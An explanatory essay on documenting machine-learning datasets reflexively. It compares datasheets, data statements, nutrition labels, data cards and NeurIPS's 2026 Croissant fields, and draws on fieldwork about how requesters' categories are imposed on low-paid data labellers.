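# Reflexive dataset documentation: recording who holds power over a dataset and whose values it carries

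## What does a dataset record contain, and what does it leave out?

Reflexive dataset documentation records who made the decisions behind a machine-learning dataset, on what authority, for what reasons and against whose objections. It grew out of the standard formats that researchers have proposed since 2018 for the dataset record, the written documentation that accompanies a dataset. Those formats deal mostly with contents, sources and suitable uses. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) argued that this leaves out the unequal relations under which people produce data. They proposed reflexivity, which roughly means that the makers of a dataset examine together how their own positions and habits shape it.

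Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A dataset is a collection of these examples. In many datasets, each example has a label, which is the answer the software should learn to give, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. People choose the examples and the labels, and their choices differ. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, cites research on European states that recorded migrants' education and marital status at different levels of detail. The differences reflected how each state saw the migrants.

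### From a product idea to a finished file

In an invented example, a company that runs an online platform wants software that finds abusive comments, so it orders a dataset of 60,000 comments, each marked abusive or not. The company is the requester, the party that orders a dataset and sets its categories. Before any labeller reads a comment, someone at the company chooses the two categories and writes the labelling guidelines, which tell labellers which label to give. Miceli and colleagues found much the same order of events in commercial computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images. Requesters there started with a product and the revenue they expected from it, then worked back to instructions for the people handling the data.

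The invented company then collects its data by copying comments from its own platform, and the people who wrote them become data subjects, most of them without knowing it. Other requesters pay someone to gather material. A Western European maker of identity-verification systems asked an outsourcing firm for pictures of human faces in five ethnicities: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The outsourcing firm's founder told Miceli and colleagues that it was "very debatable" whether those five could classify people around the world. Nobody negotiates the categories in assignments like this. The requester sends written instructions, project managers brief the workers, and the workers start collecting.

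The invented company hires an outsourcing firm to label the comments. Such firms employ or contract data workers and sell their work to requesters. (Some requesters instead post the tasks on a crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where individuals pick up small jobs online.) The firm assigns 120 workers, and three of them label each comment. Together they produce 180,000 labels, an average of 1,500 per worker. The company keeps the majority label for each comment, so the finished file has 60,000 labels. Three votes on two categories always produce a majority, so nobody has to discuss a disputed comment. Unless the company also saves the individual votes, a later user cannot tell which comments the labellers disagreed on.

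At a Buenos Aires firm that Miceli and colleagues call Emérita, a person from outside the team then checks the work, marks it right or wrong, and records the percentage and who was responsible for each mistake. The firm fixes the errors before the client notices. Since the firm works to the client's categories, "right" presumably means what the client would accept.

Users are the last people in the chain. Outsourcing firms seldom publish datasets, though Action Data, the researchers' name for the Sofia firm that had collected the faces, had released two as part of its marketing. When a requester or a research group publishes a dataset, engineers who have met nobody earlier in the chain use it, and the dataset record is most of the information they have about it.

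People along this chain can be socially far apart. Emérita had around 200 data employees at its Buenos Aires branch. It recruited young people from slums, who mostly worked four-hour shifts at the minimum wage. Action Data had three salaried staff and a pool of about 60 contractors, and it worked with refugees from the Middle East, whom it paid per picture or annotation. Its clients were mostly in North America and western Europe. Miceli and colleagues observed both firms in 2019 and drew on thirty interviews, some with managers and engineers elsewhere. They warn against generalising to every production setting. The sequence of stages is unlikely to be peculiar to these two firms, but how little say the workers have may well vary more.

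### Four formats for the record

In 2024 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, encouraged dataset authors to use established documentation standards. Its examples included datasheets, data statements, nutrition labels and data cards. All four date from 2018 to 2022, and each addresses a somewhat different concern.

The datasheet is the most general kind of record. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Machine learning had nothing comparable, and they feared that developers would unknowingly train models on unsuitable data in fields such as criminal justice, hiring or finance. Their questions are in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling,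 uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues want the dataset's makers to read all the questions before collecting any data and to write the answers themselves, because the exercise is meant to prompt reflection as well as inform later users.

Some of the questions about people are searching, such as whether individuals consented and could withdraw, and who collected the data and how much they were paid. The labelling questions are less thorough. They cover what cleaning or labelling was done, whether the raw data were kept and whether the software is available, but not who wrote the categories or guidelines. Product teams also influenced the final list. In trials at two large American technology companies, they tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues deleted the section and spread such questions across the stages.

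*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) covers datasets of speech and text. It addresses the problem of software trained on one population's language and then used on another's. In its imagined example, an American hospital builds a system that reads local tweets for signs of infectious disease, and a hospital in Abuja adopts it. The system fails there because one component, trained only on carefully edited British and American English, discards most of the Abuja tweets as not English. A data statement therefore gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the speakers, the labellers and whoever developed the labelling guidelines.

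The sample statement for a collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech describes who labelled the tweets and how they were collected. Of 1,065 crowdworkers, only the country of residence is known. Sixteen expert labellers, thirteen women and three men, were chosen for their understanding of intersectional feminism, and twelve of them gave Danish as their sole native language. The statement traces some of the search terms used to collect the tweets to feminist Facebook groups and others to the researchers' intuition. The schema has no heading, though, for who fixed the definition of hate speech or whether a labeller could dispute it. It records the guideline writers' ages and native languages, but not their authority over the other labellers.

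In *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) propose a quick diagnostic for datasets, modelled on the panel on food packaging. It is meant for people like the 74 per cent of respondents to their survey who said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model. The Label has seven modules, which run from basic metadata and provenance through summary statistics to comparisons with outside sources such as a census. Software can generate part of it. The provenance module records a source and an author to contact. Only the metadata module is compulsory, and it covers things like file format, size, licence and the share of missing cells, so a team could complete a valid Label without mentioning any data workers.

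Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed the last of the four, *Data Cards*, at Google over 24 months. They wrote 22 cards with 12 teams and distilled a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. Participants in their studies had complained that existing documentation was too dense and technical for non-specialists. A card is a set of short summaries that grow more detailed from left to right. It includes explanations and rationales that nobody could infer from the data alone, so it comes closer to recording why people decided as they did. But the cards are written for "agents", people who review a dataset or can decide how it gets used. Pushkarna and colleagues expressly exclude members of the public who use the resulting products and may have supplied the data, and recommend a different document for them.

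### What a conference requires in 2026

Since 2025 NeurIPS has required dataset authors to supply a newer format, the Croissant file, which is a standardised description that software can read. In May 2026 the chairs of its dataset track announced that the file must also contain a minimal set of "Responsible AI" fields (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). These cover limitations, biases, sensitive information, validated uses, social impact, synthetic content, source datasets and the activities that produced the data. NeurIPS warns that leaving them out may be grounds for rejection. The four hosting sites it prefers (Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML) automatically generate only the core of the file, which covers the name, licence, files and columns, so authors have to add everything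 about people themselves.

The older formats are still in use alongside the new one. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats the datasheet as the existing standard and adds security questions to it. In *Data Statements from Technical Concept to Community Practice*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman aim to improve data statements and encourage their use. MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the new format, presents it in the *Croissant RAI Specification* as a way to make existing documentation easier to publish and find.

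The 2026 fields call for more information about data workers than a datasheet does. The guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, the online form for filling them in, tells authors to give the human teams' affiliations, language background and location, and for crowdsourced work the platform, screening criteria and pay. It describes this part as covering the full chain of decisions and actions, but each entry pairs an activity with whoever performed it. A requester who set the categories but never handled the data could easily go unmentioned.

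### What the formats have in common

Miceli and colleagues had already looked for this sort of omission in 2021, when they compared six proposals and applications: the datasheet, the data statement, the Nutrition Label, a scheme for academic datasets by Stuart Geiger and colleagues, and two datasheets that other teams had written for their own datasets. Part of their tally follows.

| What the documentation covers | Of the six |
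|---|---|
| Composition of the dataset | 5 |
| Collection process | 5 |
| Actors involved (funders, data workers, data subjects) | 5 |
| Intended uses | 4 |
| Composition and diversity of the team | 4 |
| Pay of the workers | 3 |
| Definitions and instructions for labelling | 2 |
| Production settings and hierarchies | 1 |
| Procedures for resolving discrepancies | 1 |
| Rationale for the framing of collection and for the labelling categories | 1 |

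The comparison is rough. Three of the six are datasheets, so they are hardly independent of one another, and a tick means only that a topic comes up, however little is said about it. The comparison also predates Data Cards and the Croissant fields. Still, five of the six list the actors, and only one deals with the hierarchy among them.

It is possible to ask about the things these records omit. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) provides a template that a team fills in when it specifies what data it needs. The template has an entry for the stakeholders consulted, which includes the question "How were conflicting needs resolved?" An honest answer might take two sentences. The fields that NeurIPS requires in 2026 include nothing equivalent.

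### Two truthful answers

A datasheet includes one question about who created the dataset and on whose behalf, and another about whether it identifies any subpopulations, for example by age or gender. Miceli and colleagues single out both questions as useful but insufficient. Gebru and colleagues answered both for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 face images from online news that researchers use to test face recognition.

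The answer about who created the dataset names four people, most of them researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst when it came out in 2007, and a separate entry names the National Science Foundation as funder, so a reader knows whom to contact. But the photographs came from news stories, so newspapers and agencies had in effect decided whose faces could be included, and 77.5 per cent of the people in the dataset are men. A reader could not learn this from the creators' names. For the invented comment dataset, the answer to the same question would name the platform company, the outsourcing firm and perhaps the 120 labellers, but not who at the company defined abuse or what happened when a labeller thought the definition was wrong.

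The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild takes its information on subpopulations from a paper published after the dataset, for which three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image for age, perceived gender and race. It reports the racial shares as 83.5 per cent White, 8.47 per cent Black and 8.03 per cent Asian. These total 100 per cent, so everyone was placed in one of three categories. The datasheet doesn't explain why there are three, and the question on subpopulations doesn't require it to. The identity-verification company in Miceli and colleagues' fieldwork wanted five categories. A man from Beirut would be classed as Middle Eastern in that company's dataset but would have to be White, Black or Asian in Labeled Faces in the Wild, and both teams could complete their datasheets accurately.

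For the invented dataset, the answer under subpopulations would be "no", because the comments carry no information about who wrote them. But if the guidelines count a certain slur as abusive wherever it occurs, they would also count comments in which members of the insulted group use the word among themselves. A later user who reads the "no" would have no reason to check for this.

Every group of questions in a datasheet ends with an invitation to add other comments, and Gebru and colleagues say their list is neither complete nor prescriptive. A willing team could therefore record who had the power to decide what the data would be and whose values those decisions served. But a team that answers only the listed questions can be accurate throughout and still leave out both. Knowing who made the decisions also doesn't tell a reader whose values they served, because a manager who picks the categories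 may be acting on an advertiser's wishes, and the labellers who each apply them 1,500 times may agree with neither.

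## What does reflexivity mean, and why ask about power as well as bias?

The members of a dataset team probably share many of the values their data serve and no longer notice them, which makes those values hard to record. Sociologists have the same problem when they study their own society. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) wanted researchers to study themselves and their profession with the tools they use on everyone else, which he called reflexivity. He tried this in his own fieldwork. While he was studying marriage customs in Algeria, he also studied them in the French mountain village where he grew up, partly to observe what he was doing when he turned people into objects of research.

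### Three sources of distortion

Bourdieu thought three things distort a researcher's picture of society. Wacquant (2006), in *Pierre Bourdieu*, sums them up as the researcher's identity, the researcher's place in an academic field, and the detached stance of someone whose work is to observe. Miceli and colleagues turned each into a question a dataset team could ask about itself.

Identity, which here means class, gender, nationality, ethnicity and education, is the source of distortion most people think of. Miceli and colleagues ask how a worker's position affects their power to question an engineer's instructions, whereas the usual question is how a person's background affects their judgement. The Sofia firm paid by the picture or annotation, so a contractor who stopped to query a category would presumably have earned nothing while waiting for the reply, whatever they thought of the category.

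Researchers also inherit concepts and methods from their field, and their careers depend on colleagues who inherited the same ones. Computer vision researchers tend to treat race and gender as fixed categories that a photograph reveals. Miceli and colleagues want teams to make such assumptions explicit. The racial labels for Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, make sense only if race is visible in a news photograph. Even a labeller with no prejudice would have reproduced that assumption by doing the job properly.

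Bourdieu considered the observer's stance the most insidious of the three, and called the error it produces intellectualist or scholastic bias. People who study the world for a living tend to see it as a puzzle to interpret, while the people they study have things to get done. Miceli and colleagues apply this to phrases such as "raw data" and "ground truth", which suggest that a team found its data rather than helped make it. If the invented platform company's moderators had already deleted the worst comments, the company helped shape its dataset of 60,000 comments and should ask how else it did so.

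Wacquant's account suggests a further problem that Miceli and colleagues don't develop. The engineer who designs the labelling task may imagine a reader considering whether a comment is abusive, but the labeller has 1,500 comments to get through. Guidelines that seem clear to the engineer may be unusable at the speed the labeller has to work.

Miceli and colleagues offered these ideas as a starting point. They had not tried them with a working dataset team, and they left practical guidelines to later research with people in the industry.

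### Why introspection is not enough

People can document a dataset reflexively without publishing a personal confession. Bourdieu (2003), in *Participant Objectivation*, contrasted scientific reflexivity with a "narcissistic" kind that he saw in postmodern anthropology. He used his own past as evidence, but he thought it more important to examine the researcher's field and the habits it rewards. Susen (2016), in *The Sociological Challenge of Reflexivity in Bourdieusian Thought*, adds that Bourdieu saw this as collective work, meant to strengthen claims to objectivity.

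A labeller of the invented comments can learn something useful by introspection, such as that she marks swearing too harshly. But she can't discover by introspection that the whole project assumes one correct label per comment, or that the company saves money by never discussing the disputed ones. To discover these things, the labellers, their managers and the company's engineers would have to compare what they know, and some of them would risk more than others by speaking.

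Feminist scholars reached a similar position by another route. Donna Haraway argued in the 1980s that all knowledge is situated, meaning that it comes from a particular standpoint, and that people who claim to have no standpoint avoid responsibility for their view. Criticism among colleagues won't catch a mistake they all make, so Sandra Harding's "strong objectivity" requires scientists to examine their shared assumptions as critically as their evidence, starting from the lives of people whom those assumptions leave out. Patricia Hill Collins coined the term "matrix of domination" for the way race, class, gender and other systems of power work together in people's lives.

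Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein brought these ideas to data science in *Data Feminism* (2020), where they recommend asking "who" questions about any project. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of image labelling, adapts these questions for dataset records and proposes asking whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning produced the categories, who settled disagreements and who decided whether a label was correct. In the invented dataset, nobody settled disagreements, because the company kept the majority label.

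### Positionality statements and their critics

A more familiar way to deal with these matters is the positionality statement, in which researchers explain how their background, beliefs or identity bear on their work. It comes from qualitative research, where much depends on who did the interviewing or took the notes. Pownall and Cordoba write in *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* that some journals now require one. The data statements that Bender and Friedman proposed are somewhat similar, since they give the labellers' ages, genders and native languages.

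Savolainen, Casey and McBrayer (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, think scholars should avoid positionality statements altogether. They argue that authors cannot credibly describe their own position, because that position limits what they can see. They also consider the statements unnecessary, since science corrects bias through collective scrutiny, whatever the biographies of individual scholars. And they fear that requiring authors to disclose who they are would undermine impartiality. In an opinion piece for UnHerd (2023), Savolainen recalled criticising a Harvard professor in print while he was a foreign graduate student at a mid-tier university. The reviewers didn't know who had written the manuscript, so he believes that only his arguments counted.

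The objection about credibility doesn't apply to everything in a positionality statement. People may be blind to their prejudices and still report accurately that they don't speak Danish or have never worked in a hospital. In *Positionality statements in science*, Karhulahti (2024) defends modest statements of this kind. One example is a foreign researcher who codes medical interviews from South Korea and may miss signals that are obvious to Koreans but notice things Koreans overlook. Karhulahti suggests writing down such expectations before the study begins and treating them as assumptions that could turn out wrong. Karhulahti also rejects the idea that authors must pick group identities from a "shopping list", and argues that journals should not make statements compulsory.

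Savolainen and colleagues make a stronger case about collective scrutiny, and Bourdieu would have agreed with much of it. But scrutiny works only if the critics don't all share the same assumptions and can object without much risk to themselves. A labeller at an outsourcing firm usually can't, unlike most academic reviewers, so a dataset may never get the kind of criticism that is supposed to make statements unnecessary. To protect impartiality, a journal could keep the review blind and add the statement afterwards.

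Some of the sharpest criticism of positionality statements comes from scholars who care about unequal power. In *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, Gani and Khan (2024) argue that researchers who publicly acknowledge their privilege may relieve their own guilt and reassert their authority, especially over women of colour. In their view, the acknowledgement leaves the hierarchy in place and draws more attention to it. Pownall and Cordoba, who favour statements for all research, admit that many just list identities without explaining how these affected the work. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026), a critique in *Theory & Psychology*, shows that the dispute was still going on in May 2026.

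Disclosure can also hurt people. Glessmer (2024) relates Oswald's argument that journals and reviewers who demand statements overlook their own power and may push authors into "outing" themselves. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) warns that disclosing identities may disproportionately harm marginalised researchers, and suggests that statements need not include them.

The danger is greater for data workers, who can lose their jobs more easily. With only 120 labellers on the invented dataset, a table of each person's age, gender and native language could let a manager work out who had complained about the guidelines. Totals for the whole group would be safer. A statement about the labellers would also leave out the person at the company who defined abuse, even though that person had far more influence on the data than any labeller.

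### Reflexivity as a procedure

In *QUINTA* (short for Quantitative Intersectional Data), Boyd (2025) tries to make reflexivity a routine part of data work. Intersectionality is the idea, from Black feminist thought, that inequalities such as those of race and gender combine in ways a researcher would miss by studying them one at a time. At each of six stages (design, collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation), Boyd asks who is in the data, how the methods build in or amplify inequality, and what position the researcher holds in relation to the data.

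Her test case is #metoo on Twitter. The activist Tarana Burke began the "me too" movement against sexual violence in 2006 to support women of colour, but the hashtag went viral in October 2017 after a tweet by the actor Alyssa Milano. Boyd started with these two women's accounts and repeatedly added accounts that had used the hashtag and been mentioned by those already collected. She then analysed the network of hashtags in two ways. In the conventional analysis she removed the least connected hashtags, while in the alternative she removed #metoo itself, the most connected, which made smaller communities visible around tags such as #metooqueer, #metoodisabled and #metooblackchurch.

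Her account of cleaning the data may be a more useful model for a dataset record. She had kept only tweets in English. Her procedure included asking whom this silenced, and she answered that it was mainly people writing in East Asian languages, and probably Spanish-speaking Americans too. She didn't fix the gap, but readers know that it exists and how it arose. She also reports that Indigenous communities in the United States are entirely missing from the results.

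This is one case, and Boyd both designed the procedure and carried it out. She built the alternative analysis to find small communities, so its success in finding them doesn't show that the questions would help another team. A lone researcher can complete the procedure without consulting anyone represented in the data, which makes it closer to introspection than Bourdieu's version is. Boyd warns that the procedure could become a "fig leaf" if people use it without real engagement.

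### The argument from bias to power

Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power is meant to explain why it matters who had the authority to define a dataset's labels, even if the labels are good. Symbolic power is the authority to name and classify things so that the classification passes as natural. Wacquant and Akçaoğlu (2017), in *Practice and symbolic power in Bourdieu*, define it more briefly as "the capacity for consequential categorization". Bourdieu calls such classifications arbitrary, meaning that someone had discretion over them and used it in line with their own interests, not that they are random. The identity-verification company presumably used its discretion this way when it settled on five ethnicities.

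The concept is hard to test because labellers' objections to a category are evidence that someone imposed it, but if they accept the category, a follower of Bourdieu can say that the imposition worked so well that nobody noticed. In the fieldwork for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, the labels mostly matched what the workers saw in the images, which might just mean that the labels were sensible. Researchers could test the concept better by asking people to sort the images before showing them any categories.

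Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, build on this concept to argue that research on biased data should pay more attention to power. They begin with Facebook, which required its users to go by their real names. In 2015 its software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as real, and they lost their accounts. An engineer might blame training data with too few such names and add more. That could well have helped, but it would not have settled who decides what a real name is, or whether Facebook needed the rule at all. In outline, the argument has four steps:

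1. To measure bias in data, a team needs a true reference to compare them with.
2. Somebody chose that reference.
3. The choice belongs to people with authority over the dataset.
4. Correcting the bias therefore brings the data closer to what those people chose, and leaves their authority unexamined.

Miceli, Posada and Yang criticise a definition of bias as a systematic distortion that researchers measure by comparing a sample with reference samples from other sources. They think this definition implies a belief in absolute truth. It needn't, because a team can compare its dataset with a census and still think the census has faults. But their argument still works with the weaker claim that every measurement needs some reference, which is hard to deny.

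The choice of reference can decide whether an audit finds bias. Software might flag 100 of the invented comments in which members of an insulted group use a slur among themselves. If the company's guidelines count that slur as abusive wherever it occurs, all 100 flags are correct by the company's standard, so an audit of false alarms (harmless comments that the software flags) finds no bias against the group. If members of the group supply the reference instead and consider the comments harmless, all 100 flags are false alarms.

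The claim that somebody chose the reference is convincing for abuse or race, where reasonable people would draw the lines differently. It is much less interesting for a label such as "contains a web link". Someone decided to ask about links, but the question has a right answer, and a labeller who misses a link has made an error. Miceli, Posada and Yang write that data never represent an absolute truth, which is too sweeping for cases like this. They would do better to claim that people choose the questions and the categories, and that the room this leaves for choosing the answers varies from label to label.

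Whether the choice belongs to those with authority is a factual question. Much research on crowdwork treats labellers' opinions as a source of error and tries to limit them. This assumes that labellers are free enough to follow their own judgement, but Miceli, Posada and Yang point out that many work to definitions from clients and managers and risk a ban from the platform if they don't. Low income also makes workers unlikely to dispute a definition. The data workers the researchers interviewed in Argentina earned the equivalent of US$1.80 an hour, and one crowdworker in Venezuela had a pension worth a dollar a month.

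Outsiders do sometimes set the reference, however, as in one of the best-known studies of bias. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies people's gender from photographs. Darker-skinned women were up to 44 times as likely as lighter-skinned men to be misclassified. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the faces and the correct answers themselves, and challenged the companies' authority by measuring bias in their products.

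A bias audit doesn't normally ask who set the reference, but the same team could ask that too. Miceli, Posada and Yang also make a stronger claim, borrowing a phrase from Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, that bias is "a seductive diversion" from more basic matters. To support it, they would need evidence about what teams neglect while correcting bias, but their paper is a commentary with selected examples and, as they say, not a systematic review.

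Their best example doesn't depend on the four steps. Whether two photographs show the same person is a question with a right answer, and engineers can reduce the errors for every group. But fewer errors would also give a government a better tool for tracking its opponents. So accuracy isn't the only issue, even for someone who has no doubts about truth in data.

### The case for measuring bias

Miceli, Posada and Yang concede more to the bias approach than their title suggests. They call it insufficient but not wrong, and accept that correcting bias sometimes reduces harm. For the people affected, that may matter more than anything else in the dispute. If a bank's software locks a woman out because it can't match her face to her passport, she needs a lower error rate now, and even a thorough account of who commissioned the training data would help her little.

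Measurement also gives critics specific claims to contest. If the company behind the invented dataset publishes its false-alarm rates for different groups and the definition of abuse used to calculate them, others can apply their own definition and compare the results. An allegation that the dataset reflects the platform's power is harder to check unless critics name a decision and its effect.

An analysis of power also brings values. Miceli, Posada and Yang say there is no apolitical standpoint from which to call out bias, and the same must hold for calling out power. A platform has authority over its labellers and over people who post threats, and most readers will object to one more than the other. Boyd looked for the smallest communities because she had decided they deserved more attention. She says so, which lets a reader who disagrees see how that commitment affected the method.

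Research that asks about power can still use numbers. The phrase "studying up" comes from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who urged her colleagues to study elites as well as the poor. *Studying up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to the software that American courts use to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial, and shifts the research questions from the fairness of the scores to the people who hold authority in the courts. A team working on the invented comments could similarly count how often labellers disagreed with one another and how often they queried the guidelines, and record how the company responded to those queries.

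## Who decides what a label says?

On commercial labelling projects, the requester usually makes the final decision about what a label means, and labellers seldom contest it. Much of the evidence comes from fieldwork for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. In 2019 the researchers spent several weeks at Emérita in Buenos Aires and Action Data in Sofia, watching people label images and interviewing labellers and managers. They also interviewed managers of larger outsourcing firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and visited a computer vision company in Berlin that orders labelled images. They did 24 interviews in all.

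### From the requester to the labeller

In one project in Sofia, workers labelled photographs of damaged cars. A Spanish company supplied the photographs, a PDF of step-by-step instructions, and a labelling platform tailored to the job. Labellers picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and recorded its type and severity. Eva, the founder of Action Data, explained the task in English, and Ali, a labeller who also managed the project, translated her explanation into Arabic for colleagues who needed it. Ali then answered questions, checked the outlines every day, and called people into the office when their labels diverged. Eva did the final quality control.

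Eva believed the Spanish company was developing an app for reporting damage to insurers. Ali didn't know what the photographs were for and hadn't asked. The labellers therefore had to rely heavily on the instructions, since whether to outline a faint scratch presumably depends on whether an insurer would pay for it.

According to Eva, most labelling problems arise because people misunderstand the requirements or interpret the same image differently, so she invested in "the standardization of everyone's understanding". She had a point, because if some labellers outline a whole dented door and others only the dent, software trained on the results will do neither reliably. The researchers don't consider standardisation harmful in itself, but they object when profit alone guides it and when nobody records who set the standard or why.

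### When a labeller disagrees

When labellers at Emérita had a doubt, they asked a reviewer. If the reviewer couldn't resolve it, the question went to the team leader, then to the quality assurance department, and finally to the requester. Both firms relied more on passing questions up in this way than on discussion among labellers. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled a project on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. She may have been right about that, but the only evidence she mentioned was the client's correction.

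On one unusual project, the client sent no categories. It was a large local company trying out several outsourcing firms, and it wanted them to count and classify the vehicles driving into a petrol station. Three labellers, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst named Nati worked from an hour of video. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and later added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They weren't sure whether an SUV was a car, or whether ambulances needed their own category. Nati said they tried to guess what the client would value most. They could instead have asked what each distinction would be useful for.

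To save time, each labeller counted a single category, so nobody gave a second opinion on any vehicle. Nati wondered how to check the results, because the client would not pay for a cross-check. The team was competing for a contract and had more reason than usual to please the client, so labellers may defer less in routine work than they did here. Some labellers also found freedom a burden. At both firms, labellers said clear instructions and fewer classes made their work easier, especially when deadlines were short.

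### Seven ethnicities for one client, five for another

In another Sofia project, a local computer vision company wanted to train face recognition software on the kind of pictures people keep on their phones, such as selfies and a child holding a cat. Labellers drew a box around each face and gave it a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". Eva didn't know where the pictures came from or whether the people in them knew about the project.

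Ali found the task easy and said nobody had asked him a question about it. When the interviewer doubted that she could tell whether someone was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said that everything was clear. Yet the client's list had no category for people from the Middle East, where nearly all of Action Data's labellers came from.

The same firm took the order, described by Miceli and colleagues, for faces in five ethnicities. That list did include "Middle Eastern", but it had a single category for Asians. A woman from Seoul would therefore be labelled Korean for one client and Asian for the other. The workers' own ideas about ethnicity can't explain the difference, because both lists came from clients. Miceli and colleagues also trace such lists to a technical requirement that classification software of this kind have mutually exclusive categories, even for something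 as contested as race. Someone with a Korean mother and a Mexican father therefore has to go into one category.

Eva called the five categories debatable, but her firm collected the faces anyway. When the researchers asked what she would do about a doubtful label in the phone pictures, she said the firm would ask the client and "usually obey everything that they say", because the client's interpretation usually made sense. Anna, an intern at the firm, suspected clients would prefer an outsourcing company that "doesn't ask too many questions".

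*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* attributes this deference to what Bourdieu called symbolic power. That explanation fits Ali, who found the labels natural, better than it fits Eva. She could see that the five categories were open to dispute, but followed them because a client was paying. The difference matters for a dataset record because someone could have written down Eva's objection, while Ali had none.

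### Instructions, tools and pay

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, examined how requesters get this obedience. *Dispositif* is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of statements, practices and objects through which power works, such as a prison. Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people at companies that order data. Their material came from an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires and three crowdwork platforms operating in Venezuela, which they call Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub.

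The instructions often assumed an American point of view. "Foreign language" meant any language but English, and the examples of mail trucks all belonged to the United States Postal Service. One task required workers to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, categories that made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. Other definitions served a commercial purpose. A social media company had workers decide whether posts were "building awareness", meaning publicity for a brand or product. A post praising a restaurant's karaoke would count, but one raising awareness of a political cause would not.

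Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech for Workerhub, disagreed with requesters about what was hateful. He said they would not regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently, and that they marked work as wrong when it did not meet their standard. Most of the other examples show only that a requester chose a category, but this one shows how a requester could get a label that the labeller thought was false.

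Requesters do revise their guidelines. One whose guidelines covered pedestrians sitting on the ground or a bench later added a label for people lying down, having apparently overlooked those who sleep on the street. But none of the three platforms let workers add a label or propose a change to one. Workers had to choose from the requester's categories, which were already listed in the software. Only Clickrating gave them room for comments, so workers on the other two platforms had nowhere to record an objection.

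The platforms also scored workers' accuracy, in three ways:

- They showed a worker the same item again and checked for the same answer.
- They compared the worker's answers with existing labels.
- They compared them with other workers' answers and assumed that the most common one was correct.

Workers adapted by writing one another Spanish guides that translated the instructions and explained how to keep a high score. The guides helped people who struggled with English, but also steered them towards the majority's answers.

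Shared guides make agreement less informative. Suppose three labellers each have a one-in-five chance of mislabelling a comment. If they judge independently, the majority will be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If they all copy the answer from the same guide, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the labels will be unanimous. A dataset record that reports high agreement should therefore state whether the labellers could consult one another and what happened to those who disagreed.

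Fear of losing money also discourages objections. One task document told workers "We value your individual opinion", then warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid". The Venezuelan workers earned about US$20 a week on average, and the platforms paid out only once a worker had accumulated a minimum of between US$5 and US$12. A worker banned just below the threshold could lose a quarter to more than half of an average week's earnings. Workerhub banned one worker, Juan, despite his high accuracy, and he never found out why. He believed the platform also banned people who asked questions in its chat channel.

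In Buenos Aires, by contrast, Emérita paid a regular salary. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* puts it at US$1.70 an hour, which left workers well below the poverty line. Many were still proud to have a desk job. Nati, who had started as a labeller after she and her mother both lost their jobs, said she now felt appreciated. Gratitude may discourage workers from objecting as effectively as the threat of a ban does.

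These workers sometimes had to provide the data they labelled. For a large e-commerce company, they photographed their own and their relatives' identity documents, altered some of the copies to make fakes, and later labelled each one authentic or fake. They signed consent forms, but some were uneasy. A manager said she had to convince them that nothing bad would happen, but couldn't tell them too much about the client's idea because the firm had signed a confidentiality agreement.

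Miceli and Posada think requesters would get better data if they explained the purpose of a task and let workers question it. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, a summary for general readers, they add that companies open to workers' feedback found and corrected errors faster. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from interviews and observation, and they give no error rates.

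### How far the fieldwork goes

The Argentine evidence in the 2020 and 2022 papers almost certainly comes from one firm. The 2022 paper gives its Buenos Aires firm a new code name, Alamo, but the informants include a Nati, an Elisabeth and a Noah, as at Emérita, and one of Eva's remarks appears in both papers. The Venezuelan material is new, and it matters because similar patterns appeared where software did most of the managing.

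The researchers also chose firms where they expected to see power exercised. They picked traditionally managed firms because a clear hierarchy would make decisions easier to trace, and they expected tensions to be more prominent among workers from vulnerable groups. Firms that hire such workers were also the most willing to give the researchers access. Results from a cooperative of well-paid labellers might be very different.

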